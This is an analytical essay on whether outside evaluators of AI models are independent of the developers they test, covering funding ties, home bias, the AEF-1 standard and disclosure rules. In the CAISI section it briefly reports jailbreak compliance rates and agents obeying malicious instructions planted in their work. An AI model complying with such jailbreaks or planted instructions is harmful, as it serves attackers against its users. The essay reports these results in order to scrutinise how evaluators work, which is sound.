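The published record can be heavily biased even if it includes unfavourable reports. Suppose a developer commissions 20 evaluations, 10 of which are unfavourable, and blocks five of those. The public sees 15 reports, five of them critical, so the share of critical reports has fallen from a half to a third. Readers might still reasonably take those five as proof of independence.

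A narrow scope can hide more than a blocked report, because the omitted work is never done. For the acceleration report, METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, but the agreed questions excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also withheld relevant information in a few cases. Evaluators also narrow the scope for their own reasons. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for its abilities rather than its tendency to misbehave, because METR considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic risk at the time.

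Developers may prevent or deter some critical evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws together earlier research which found that developers decided who could use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probed a model risked losing access or receiving legal threats. If researchers avoid sensitive subjects for this reason, the unfavourable findings they might have reported will be missing from the published evidence. Several researchers have called for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

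However, a conflict of interest proves little about a particular finding. OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report apparently changed none of METR's conclusions. A favourable report from a paid evaluator is also what one would expect if the model were safe. In Gujarat, the colleges' backchecks were needed to prove bias, because the payments alone would not have been enough.

### A test that researchers could run

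The missing study would give the same models to evaluators with different funders and use the score equation to estimate the payment effect, b. It could work like this:

1. At least two developers supply a fixed version of a model. Every evaluator gets the same access, including a helpful-only version, and the same number of days to answer the same question, such as what share of a class of hacking tasks the model can complete.
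2. Each developer privately names the evaluators it would have chosen.
3. A lottery then decides which evaluators each developer pays. Every evaluator tests one model from a developer that pays it and one from a developer that doesn't, with a common fund covering the second fee.
4. The evaluators choose their own methods and lodge their results with a third party before seeing anyone else's. The third party publishes all of them.

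The lottery would separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice. If evaluators gave lower hacking scores to models from developers that paid them, after adjusting for each model's ability and each evaluator's strictness, b would be negative and payment would be the likely cause. If evaluators named by a developer gave its model lower scores than other evaluators did, even when it didn't pay them, the developer's choice would be biasing the findings.

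The number of evaluations needed depends on the size of the tilt. Suppose chance typically moves each score by 5 points. If two evaluators each tested the same two models, their four scores would give an estimate of the tilt, b, with a standard error of 5 points. Six such sets (24 evaluations) would detect a real tilt of 6 points about four times in five. Detecting a 3-point tilt as reliably would take 22 sets (88 evaluations). That would be a major undertaking, though 24 evaluations would not, given that outsiders supplied only about 166 of the evaluations in the 75 system cards that the ICML researchers examined.

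Those figures assume that the sets are independent, which would be hard to achieve with so few evaluators. If one evaluator's method suits one developer's models, repeating that pairing would repeat the same error, so the lottery would have to mix the pairs in each round. Researchers could also enter the same model twice under different names, as Singh and colleagues did on Chatbot Arena, to measure the random error directly instead of assuming it.

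Evaluators would know they were in an experiment, however, and would probably be more careful than usual. Gujarat's auditors seem to have become more accurate once they realised that someone was checking. A study of past evaluations would avoid this problem, because the original evaluators could not have prepared for it. A government-funded team could repeat a random sample of the outside tests that developers have already cited in system cards, using the same versions of the models. The study would still need the developers' help, and comparing the two sets of results would not separate the effects of payment, choice of evaluator and selective publication.

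A cheaper version could be run without asking developers for anything. Anyone can download gpt-oss, for example, so a foundation could pay some evaluators to test it, have a company with a stake in the result pay others, and compare their findings. Sending every evaluator the same transcripts to grade, as in the experiment with language models, would be cheaper still. But it would detect only lenient scoring, and would miss evaluators who favour a developer by not looking very hard for problems.

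Testing only models that anyone can download would not show whether wanting to keep access to future models biases evaluators, because they don't need the developer's permission to study downloadable ones. For METR, access may be the tie that matters most. If b came out near zero for gpt-oss, fees would look less worrying, but the test would have to include unreleased models to support the same conclusion about access.

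## Do evaluators favour companies from their own country?

An evaluator that takes no fees and doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill may still come from the same country as a developer it tests. Government institutes are the clearest case, since they answer to governments that want their own AI industries to succeed. Nobody has yet measured whether AI evaluators favour companies from their own country. Economists have measured home bias in credit ratings, where agencies rated their own governments almost a full notch higher than those of similar countries. They have also found that public contracts seldom go to foreign firms, though the reasons are harder to establish.

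### Commerce, loyalty and knowledge

An evaluator shows home bias when it treats firms from its own country better than their quality explains. It may have a commercial interest in those firms, because they are its customers or its owners have invested in them. It may be loyal to its country or afraid of its government. Or it may know home firms better, in which case a more favourable finding can be correct.

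These causes have different effects. An evaluator with a commercial interest should also favour foreign firms in which its owners or customers have invested. An evaluator acting out of loyalty should also favour firms from allied countries, and its bias should be stronger at tense moments, such as elections. An evaluator that knows home firms better should notice problems at them sooner, and this advantage should shrink when foreign firms publish more about themselves.

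People tend to trust what they recognise, so an evaluator may judge the same evidence more favourably when it comes from a company in their own country, even if they know no more about that company.

### How rating agencies grade their own governments

Rating agencies grade governments' debts as well as companies'. Fuchs and Gehring's *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* compared the grades that nine agencies from six countries gave to 143 governments between 1990 and 2013. The agencies could disagree widely, as in June 2013, when Moody's gave the United States, its home country, the top grade and the Chinese agency Dagong put it five notches lower.

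The researchers predicted each grade from the country's income, growth, inflation, debts, past defaults and politics, which explained 86 per cent of the variation in grades. Agencies graded their own country 0.95 of a notch higher than predicted. From September 2008, when the financial crisis made investors more nervous about lending to governments, they graded it 1.7 notches higher.

The United States might deserve a higher grade than such figures suggest, for example because the whole world uses its currency. Fuchs and Gehring therefore also compared only the grades that different agencies gave the same country at the same time. This follows the logic of the score equation, with the agency's nationality in place of the fee. The home advantage remained, though the finding rests on only nine pairs of agency and home country. The scale also hides some of the advantage, because the German agency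 Feri always gave Germany the top grade and could not have gone higher.

There was some sign that commercial interests influenced grades. Agencies gave higher grades to countries where banks from the agency's home country had lent heavily, and banks are among the main shareholders of most agencies. The effect was small. After September 2008, a country's share of those banks' foreign lending had to be 22 percentage points higher to raise its grade by one notch. Ireland accounted for 5.5 per cent of German banks' foreign exposure in January 2009, which would be worth about a quarter of a notch. Countries that bought a lot of the home country's exports got no measurable advantage.

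The evidence of political loyalty was weaker. Countries that voted with the agency's home country at the United Nations got higher grades only after the crisis began.

Language explained the most. After the crisis began, countries that shared an official language with the agency's home country got grades about 0.8 of a notch higher. When the researchers accounted for language, the home country's advantage shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

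The tests suggested that analysts did not understand familiar countries any better. Home agencies were not the first to change their grades when a country's fortunes changed, and if anything seemed slower. The effect of language was no smaller where an agency had opened an office or where the government published more information. Germans' trust in people from other European countries, as measured by surveys, accounted for the effect of language in Feri's grades. This suggests that analysts were more optimistic about familiar countries, though the test covers only one agency and a limited set of countries.

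Governments can also put pressure on agencies in ways that such statistics might miss. They decide which agencies' ratings count for regulation, and the United States refused to recognise Dagong in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought its case against Egan-Jones two weeks after the firm downgraded the United States in 2012, and Sean Egan said nobody would intimidate his firm. Standard & Poor's called a $5 billion government lawsuit retaliation for its own downgrade of the country. Neither case proves retaliation, and the regulator's complaint against Egan-Jones concerned false statements, but both could make an agency more hesitant to downgrade its own government.

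The study found no sign that governments which paid for their ratings got better ones. An evaluator could therefore pass every test for the influence of fees and still favour its own country. The finding about trust may matter most for AI. The analysts who misread unfamiliar countries were professionals working from published figures. An evaluator has much less to go on when judging whether a model's odd answer is a joke, a mistake or a deception.

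### Why public contracts stay at home

European governments must advertise large contracts to firms throughout the European Union, yet they almost always buy from firms in their own country. Herz and Varela-Irimia (2017), in *Border Effects in European Public Procurement*, examined 1.8 million contracts that public bodies awarded between 2010 and 2014. Only 1.3 per cent went to a firm in another country.

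Distance alone could explain some of that, since a builder in Lisbon has little reason to mend roads in Helsinki. The researchers separated distance from borders with a gravity model, which economists use to predict trade. Like gravity, trade grows with the size of two places and weakens with the distance between them. For any two of Europe's 1,361 regions, the model has this form:

expected awards = (how much region A buys) × (how much region B's firms sell) × (effect of distance) × (effect of borders)

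The model estimates the border effect by comparing pairs of regions that are equally far apart, some separated by a border and some not. Corsica, which is French, and Sardinia, which is Italian, are neighbouring islands at similar distances from both mainlands. Public bodies in Corsica awarded 99.8 per cent of their contracts to French firms, and those in Sardinia awarded 99.5 per cent to Italian firms.

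After allowing for differences in language, currency and culture, a firm in the buyer's own region was about 930 times as likely to win a contract as a foreign firm. It was only about seven times as likely as a firm elsewhere in the same country, so the national border accounts for the remaining factor of about 127. The published article, Herz and Varela-Irimia (2020), *Border effects in European public procurement*, also reports large effects for all types of goods and services.

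A factor of 127 overstates how strongly officials favour their compatriots, because when suppliers are nearly interchangeable, a foreign firm with a modest handicap loses most of its sales. If a firm loses about a tenth of its business for each 1 per cent it adds to its price, a handicap equivalent to a 62 per cent higher price would produce the whole factor. If it loses nearly a fifth, a handicap of 27 per cent would be enough.

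The factor also does not show that officials caused the handicap. The records name only the winners, so the researchers could not see which foreign firms had bid and lost. They looked instead at the 22 per cent of contracts that attracted a single bid, where the official could not favour one bidder over another. Borders mattered about as much for these contracts, so much of the effect arises because foreign firms don't bid. The national border also mattered less for the largest contracts than for the smallest, as one would expect if learning another country's rules costs about the same whatever the contract is worth.

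However, firms may stay away because they expect to lose. In a European Commission survey of 1,011 companies with experience of public procurement, 77 per cent said buyers' perceived preference for local bidders was a barrier. Herz and Varela-Irimia could not rule out home bias.

A list of the evaluators that developers invite would be just as ambiguous. If American developers mostly used American evaluators, the developers might be favouring their own country, or foreign evaluators might lack the necessary security clearances or might never have asked to take part.

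### Nationality in World Bank contracts

The World Bank lends money to poorer countries for projects such as roads and clinics. The borrowing government usually chooses the contractors, and the Bank's staff review the larger contracts. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2022) compared the effects of officials' loyalty to their own country with the effects of their knowledge of it. Using data on more than 50,000 contracts, he looked at the same Bank officials when they supervised projects in their own countries and when they worked abroad. This controls for how lenient each official is in general.

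National suppliers were about 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win when officials worked in their home country. The difference was 6 points in the strictest comparison, which also controlled for everything specific to a country in a given year.

Heinzel reasoned that officials who favoured their compatriots would tolerate more contracts awarded without open competition. Such contracts were 7 to 8 points less common when the official worked in their home country, though there was no difference in the strictest comparison. He concluded that officials were using local knowledge to find capable suppliers, as the Bank wants them to. His explanation is plausible, but the test would miss a government that held an open tender and wrote the requirements to suit a favoured firm. Heinzel also could not compare how well the chosen firms did the work.

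Election dates are better for detecting political influence, because a firm does not become more competent just before its country votes. In *Foreign Aid and Power Play*, Boucher, Chauvet and Ferry (2024) found that the World Bank contracts foreign firms won were 43 per cent larger in the six months before an election in their home country. Contracts won by local firms were 96 per cent larger in the six months before an election in the borrowing country. Both patterns appeared mainly where companies may donate to candidates. The effect for foreign firms was more likely where their country had colonial ties to the borrower or gave it a lot of aid.

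The researchers think that governments were pressing borrowers to choose firms from their own countries, though they acknowledge that firms facing an uncertain election at home may instead look harder for business abroad. That explanation is less convincing for the whole pattern, given the role of donations and colonial ties.

A country's share of contracts is much weaker evidence of favouritism. According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, Chinese firms won 29.2 per cent of the value of international contracts from World Bank borrowers in fiscal years 2013 to 2022. American firms won 2.4 per cent, although the United States is one of the Bank's largest contributors. Critics could attribute the difference to Chinese subsidies, since the Chinese state owned or controlled eight of the ten largest Chinese contractors in 2020. But the Center for Global Development, an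 American research institute, found no significant relationship between Chinese firms' share of a project and how well the project turned out.

### An American institute tests Chinese models

Federal law requires the US Commerce Department to help American businesses compete for those World Bank contracts, according to GAO. The department also houses CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, he announced that it would evaluate American and "adversary" AI systems and represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI therefore has a conflict of interest whenever it compares American models with Chinese ones, however careful its staff are.

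CAISI published its best-known comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The results favoured the American models on nearly every count:

- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
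- With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8 per cent.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
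- One American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

Lutnick said that the report showed that "American AI dominates".

The last two results are the most open to objection. A test that counts only falsehoods favoured by the Chinese government cannot show whether American models repeat those favoured by the American government. The cost figure concerns a single American model, so it doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general. The security results could matter to any user, and they depended less on the tester's judgment because the requests were plainly malicious.

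Other testers had already found the same weakness. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, and the University of Pennsylvania put 50 harmful requests to DeepSeek's R1, which complied with all of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 per cent, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model that anyone can download, complied with 96 per cent. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak by more than one measure, but comparing models by nationality could easily mislead readers about why.

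These testers were American too, so agreement among the evaluators does not rule out a shared bias. CAISI's findings about OpenAI and DeepSeek were also presented differently. When CAISI found security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, it worked with the company, which later described this as a successful partnership. CAISI announced DeepSeek's faults itself, in a report that a cabinet secretary promoted. Both sets of findings may be accurate, but a reader who compared the two announcements would get a more favourable impression of the American product.

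CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. This praise is some evidence that CAISI was not trying to disparage Chinese AI, but a capable rival also strengthens the case for more support for American industry.

### Britain, the European Union and China

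Britain's interests are less clear, because its government wants investment from foreign developers. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and one with OpenAI that July on working with UK AISI and possibly investing in British data centres. A harsh report on either company's model could embarrass ministers who were courting it. Any resulting bias would favour foreign companies, and a comparison of British and foreign developers would miss it.

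It is also unclear which companies count as British. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Fuchs and Gehring had the same problem with Fitch, which they counted as American although a French company owned all of it until 2006. When they instead classified agencies by their owners' countries, ownership also seemed to matter. An AI evaluator might favour a developer because of the developer's owner, headquarters or language, and a study would have to test each separately.

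The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and also promotes European AI. France has its own evaluation institute, INESIA, and a prominent developer, Mistral. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory both trains models and assesses them. In 2025 it assessed Chinese and foreign models and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", the levels of danger it considered unacceptable. The result was the same for both groups, so it gives no sign of home bias, though a developer that chooses its own red lines has an interest in where they are set.

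### Which countries can evaluate at all

Most countries have no evaluator of their own that could favour domestic companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examined twelve African evaluation projects and the three joint tests that the international network of government institutes has published. African researchers often wrote the questions or supplied the languages, while institutions abroad controlled the computers, the access to models and the scoring rules. Only two of the twelve projects, one from Uganda and one from South Africa, met the study's standard for high independence, and both controlled their own design and resources.

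Evaluators can end up depending on a foreign developer instead of a domestic one. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. OpenAI supplied free credits to use its models and employed several of the co-authors. The researchers published freely, but they could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have withdrawn access.

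The joint tests show a similar division among mostly rich countries. The table gives the number of tests in which each of the network's ten members had a recorded role, led part of the work, or ran models itself.

| Institute | Recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
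| France, South Korea, EU AI Office (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual test of February 2025, it marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, its staff built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform with its own scoring instructions. The automated scorers disagreed with human markers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya, which had the least control over the scoring, was among the countries best placed to notice its errors.

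Money doesn't fully explain the division, since Canada ran no models either. The study relied on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Canada or Kenya may also have chosen its role. The link between controlling resources and being independent is partly true by definition, because the researchers counted the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

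The United States and Britain can test models themselves, but both have industries or investors to please, which could bias them towards their own companies. Countries that cannot run such tests have to trust the results without checking them. Singapore may be the best placed to arbitrate because it has led part of every joint test and hosts no leading developer, though as a small trading state it has its own reasons not to offend the United States or China.

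### Could joint testing reveal home bias?

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting of the network in Seoul that coincided with its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance should make different evaluations easier to compare. A study of home bias needs comparable tests of the same models, but the three tests so far could not have supported such a study.

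The November 2024 pilot tested only Meta's Llama 3.1. If the American institute had scored it higher than the British one did, nobody could have told whether the Americans favoured an American model or scored all models generously. The score equation can separate these explanations only if the institutes test at least two models from different countries.

The second test came closer. Singapore ran Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, and members' staff marked the answers. French markers could have favoured the French model, but staff marked answers in their own country's language, so nationality and language varied together. The two models' results within a single language differed by up to 31 percentage points, in Kiswahili. If Mistral had done better in French, either the markers' bias towards a French company or its developers' fluency in French could have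 explained it.

To separate favouritism from knowledge of the language, staff from two countries could mark the same answers. Canada, for example, has many French speakers who could mark alongside French staff, although it worked on Cantonese and Farsi in that test. The institutes could also show the models' names to half the markers, chosen at random, and hide them from the rest. If French markers gave Mistral higher marks only when they knew its name, their better knowledge of French could not be the reason.

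Small biases would be hard to detect. The test used just over 6,000 translated prompts, or about 600 per language. If two teams marked all the answers in one language and disagreed about 15 per cent of them, the comparison would detect a bias of about 6 points between the two models four times in five. Detecting a 3-point bias as reliably would take about 2,600 answers from each model.

Besides marking a home model too generously, an institute may try harder, or know better how, to get good work out of it. In a test of dangerous abilities, an evaluator who favours the home model might instead try less hard to draw those abilities out. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends the same scoring criteria for every model but allows different prompts where the aim is to find out what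 each can do. Evaluators should record every change they make and its effect. If the institutes shared those records, outsiders could compare the effort that went into each model.

The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, where home bias may be easiest to hide. Two institutes could agree on every score and still publish different verdicts on whether a foreign model was safe to use. To detect such bias, each institute would have to write its conclusions from the same scores before seeing anyone else's.

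China does not belong to the network, so the network's tests cannot compare American and Chinese evaluators, the pair with the most obvious reasons to disagree. But several leading models from both countries are free to download, so Singapore could run DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss without asking either developer for permission. It could then send the unlabelled answers to American and Chinese teams and publish both sets of scores.

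## Can rules make an evaluator chosen by the developer independent?

An evaluator can do little about its nationality, but it can refuse a fee, publish its ties or take an employee with a conflict of interest off a job. Evaluators have written such rules for themselves, and Anthropic has written some for the evaluators it picks. All of these rules still let the developer choose who examines its models. They deal fairly well with money and shares, but do much less about an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

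### Refusing developers' money

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its income comes from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, from individual donors, from UK AISI and, for a small part, from a contract with the European AI Office. Having many donors should make METR less dependent on any one of them, though its donor list does not show how much each gave.

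Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has a looser rule. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, as long as it discloses this. By November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, and in 2025 it received nothing directly from developers. But 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from donations by OpenAI employees. To follow METR's rule, it would have had to replace more than a third of its income.

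When Transluce tests OpenAI's models, then, its donors include staff from a rival who have given far more than OpenAI's staff. These donors may want OpenAI to look bad, or they may just want somebody to test every developer carefully, including their own. The policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so neither percentage would include a gift from someone who had left the month before and kept their shares.

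METR's rule has a gap too, because METR accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. In the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, objecting that model use is the main product these companies sell and that METR's share is worth millions of dollars. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd if METR had to pay OpenAI to look for problems in OpenAI's models. But METR also uses the free allowance for its own research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew it would take away support for that work as well as the means of testing the developer's models.

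Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first two conditions, but whether it depends on developers operationally is debatable. A firm as large as Accenture can earn a lot from Anthropic without depending on it, so it can pass this test even though the two do business that would make a reasonable outsider doubt Accenture's findings.

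### Donors who own shares in AI companies

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that refusing a developer's money doesn't help much if the donors who replace it own part of the developer. He makes this argument about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that sets standards for outside evaluation. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one such organisation, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

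Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which tells staff to imagine publishing every detail of a tie and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks an outsider would, and suggests that few people would trust an oil-company evaluator funded by charities that oil investors had set up.

The disputed case is METR's link to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes put Moskovitz and Tuna's donated stake at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. At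 the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. A report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 per cent could cost the holder about $77 million, slightly more than the $71 million in new commitments METR had announced over six months.

The link between that stake and METR's budget is indirect. SE Gyges concedes that METR seems to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but points to $10 million that METR received from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. SE Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

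Moskovitz replied that the shares belonged entirely to his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. These replies address the charge that someone was getting rich, but don't fully answer the charge of a conflict, because a foundation has more to give away when its shares rise.

A better reply is that the tie is distant and METR's findings do not look like those of a captured evaluator. Bak-Coleman compares the evaluators to a foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris and to drug trials sponsored by manufacturers, but in both cases the company itself paid. The closest evidence on indirect ownership comes from rating agencies part-owned by banks, which rated countries only slightly more favourably where their home banks had lent heavily. In May 2026, METR said publicly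 that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not "adequately support its conclusion", and it criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Some of the same donors fund AI safety because they fear AI, which would push an evaluator towards alarm.

This reply answers the concern about bias fairly well, but the concern about trust less well. Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure and whether the public can accept it as legitimate, which a few critical reports can't settle. On the evidence, his complaint about staff is more worrying than his complaint about donors. A donor's shares affect an evaluator's employees only indirectly, but a possible job or a friendship affects them personally. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges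 notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The Forum's main answer to such worries is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations published in December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Evaluators largely set this standard for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to AEF-1.

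American accountants also wrote their own auditing standards until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave that task to a new oversight board. People who do a job know its temptations, but they are less likely to write a rule that would make them lose staff or donors.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the clauses on independence looking for conflicts that they would let through.

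| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer did not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | A rival developer controls the evaluator |
| Policy | The evaluator publishes and applies a policy on conflicts of interest | Policies as different as METR's and Transluce's on donations from developers' staff |
| Equity | The evaluator discloses certain shareholdings, including a rival's stake in it | Shares that an evaluator has given to a sibling, or that its donors own |
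| Employment | The evaluator states whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Job talks, a job that ended last month, or past consulting |

AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Interpreted broadly, this covers everything in the right-hand column. Bak-Coleman's criticism is strongest against the checklist, because busy evaluators and readers will focus on its specific questions. Under the general duty, the evaluator decides what is relevant, and people are poor judges of which ties influence them.

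He also criticizes the standard for ignoring what other fields have learned. Its 39 references are nearly all about AI, and about a third are the contributors' own work. By contrast, the conflict policy that many medical journals share takes about a page.

### Job talks, former jobs and rivals' stakes

One of the evaluators in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which doesn't cover job talks. METR disclosed the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so it was more open than the checklist required. But readers had to find the conflict in the text after seeing a reassuring answer in the checklist.

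American auditing rules go further by requiring an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to tell the audit firm, which must then take that person off the audit. Such a rule would burden METR, whose staff of about 35 includes few people who can do this work. It would still be worthwhile, because a job offer is one of the few ties that might matter more to an employee than the evaluator's whole reputation. Bak-Coleman imagines an offer that quadruples someone's salary. The employee would then get most of V in the inequality for repeat business, while the evaluator would bear most of L.

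Conflicts of interest from former jobs are more common. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the system card for its GPT-4o model, then later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither case is evidence of bias. A former employee may be unusually good at spotting what a company has left out, or may hold a grudge against it. But *PNAS*, a scientific journal, treats any interest from the previous 48 months as relevant, and an author can comply by adding one sentence. The field may be too small to exclude such people, but its reports should still disclose their former jobs.

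In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1, but the standard would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. AEF-1's clause on control covers only control by the developer under assessment, so even a controlling stake held by Anthropic would not break it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

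Goodfire could have a reason to judge OpenAI harshly because Anthropic owns a stake in it, and a reason to be lenient because of OpenAI's reported interest in buying it. These pressures would not necessarily cancel out, and readers could not tell which was stronger. When professional bodies of American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, their rules let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule for AI could let Goodfire's researchers share their analysis of a model's inner workings while an assessor without such ties wrote the conclusions.

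### The promise of future access

The most important conflict of interest for evaluators like METR is their hope that the developer will give them access again, and disclosure is least useful for this conflict. Nearly every evaluator has it, so disclosing it would not help a reader tell one evaluator from another. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this conflict at all.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed, comes closer. Besides its conditions on ownership, side business and pay, it calls on companies to shield evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings. This includes funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. An evaluator with those protections could criticise a developer without risking bankruptcy, but the letter does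 not call on the developer to invite that evaluator back.

The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. That would weaken any one evaluator's incentive to be lenient, since another might report what it had left out. Evaluators should be able to talk to the company's board without going through managers, and to publish their findings with only time-limited redactions to protect a few interests, such as security and customers' data. They should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

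Two months later, OpenAI's assessors, including Transluce, accepted terms that fell short of these conditions on access and publication. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity, and Transluce chairs the Forum that published it. He may have reasonably decided that a limited assessment was better than none. But when an evaluator publicly calls certain conditions the minimum and then accepts less, it shows how little bargaining power it has with a developer that can invite someone else.

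In October METR proposed similar terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of limits on access, according to Reuters. Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms of engagement, so that a developer could not shop for an evaluator willing to accept worse ones. They would also require disclosure of financial relationships and a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor. To enforce such rules, they propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The government would have to approve its standards.

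Standard terms would remove one way for developers to reward lenient evaluators. If every evaluator insisted on the same access and publication rights, a developer could not offer lenient ones better terms, but it could still choose them over stricter ones.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Most of these rules rely on readers to adjust for an evaluator's disclosed ties. An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that readers adjust too little. Students guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

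Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know about the reward, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had raised it. Disclosure therefore left the guessers worse off and the advisers better off.

The researchers offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice, or because they feel that having warned people makes exaggeration fair. Either could affect an AI evaluator that has listed its ties at the top of a report, though the second seems more likely, because few evaluators would consciously inflate a score.

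Unlike the students who advised strangers in the coin experiment, an evaluator has a reputation to protect and may have expert readers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers discount conflicted advice too little than that professionals would exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. METR's warning about what OpenAI could have blocked in the GPT-5.6 Sol report is more useful than a list of ties, but readers still have to guess how much to discount the findings.

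Disclosure works better when the expert can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it, and their advice was less biased. A rule that made evaluators publish their talks about jobs with developers, or their donors' shareholdings, might therefore work mainly by leading evaluators to avoid ties they would be embarrassed to report. It could not lead them to avoid depending on developers for future access, because they need access to do evaluations.

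### Bans on side business and job moves

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act went beyond disclosure by banning auditors from selling their audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. The Forum's letter has a similar condition, the one Accenture fails.

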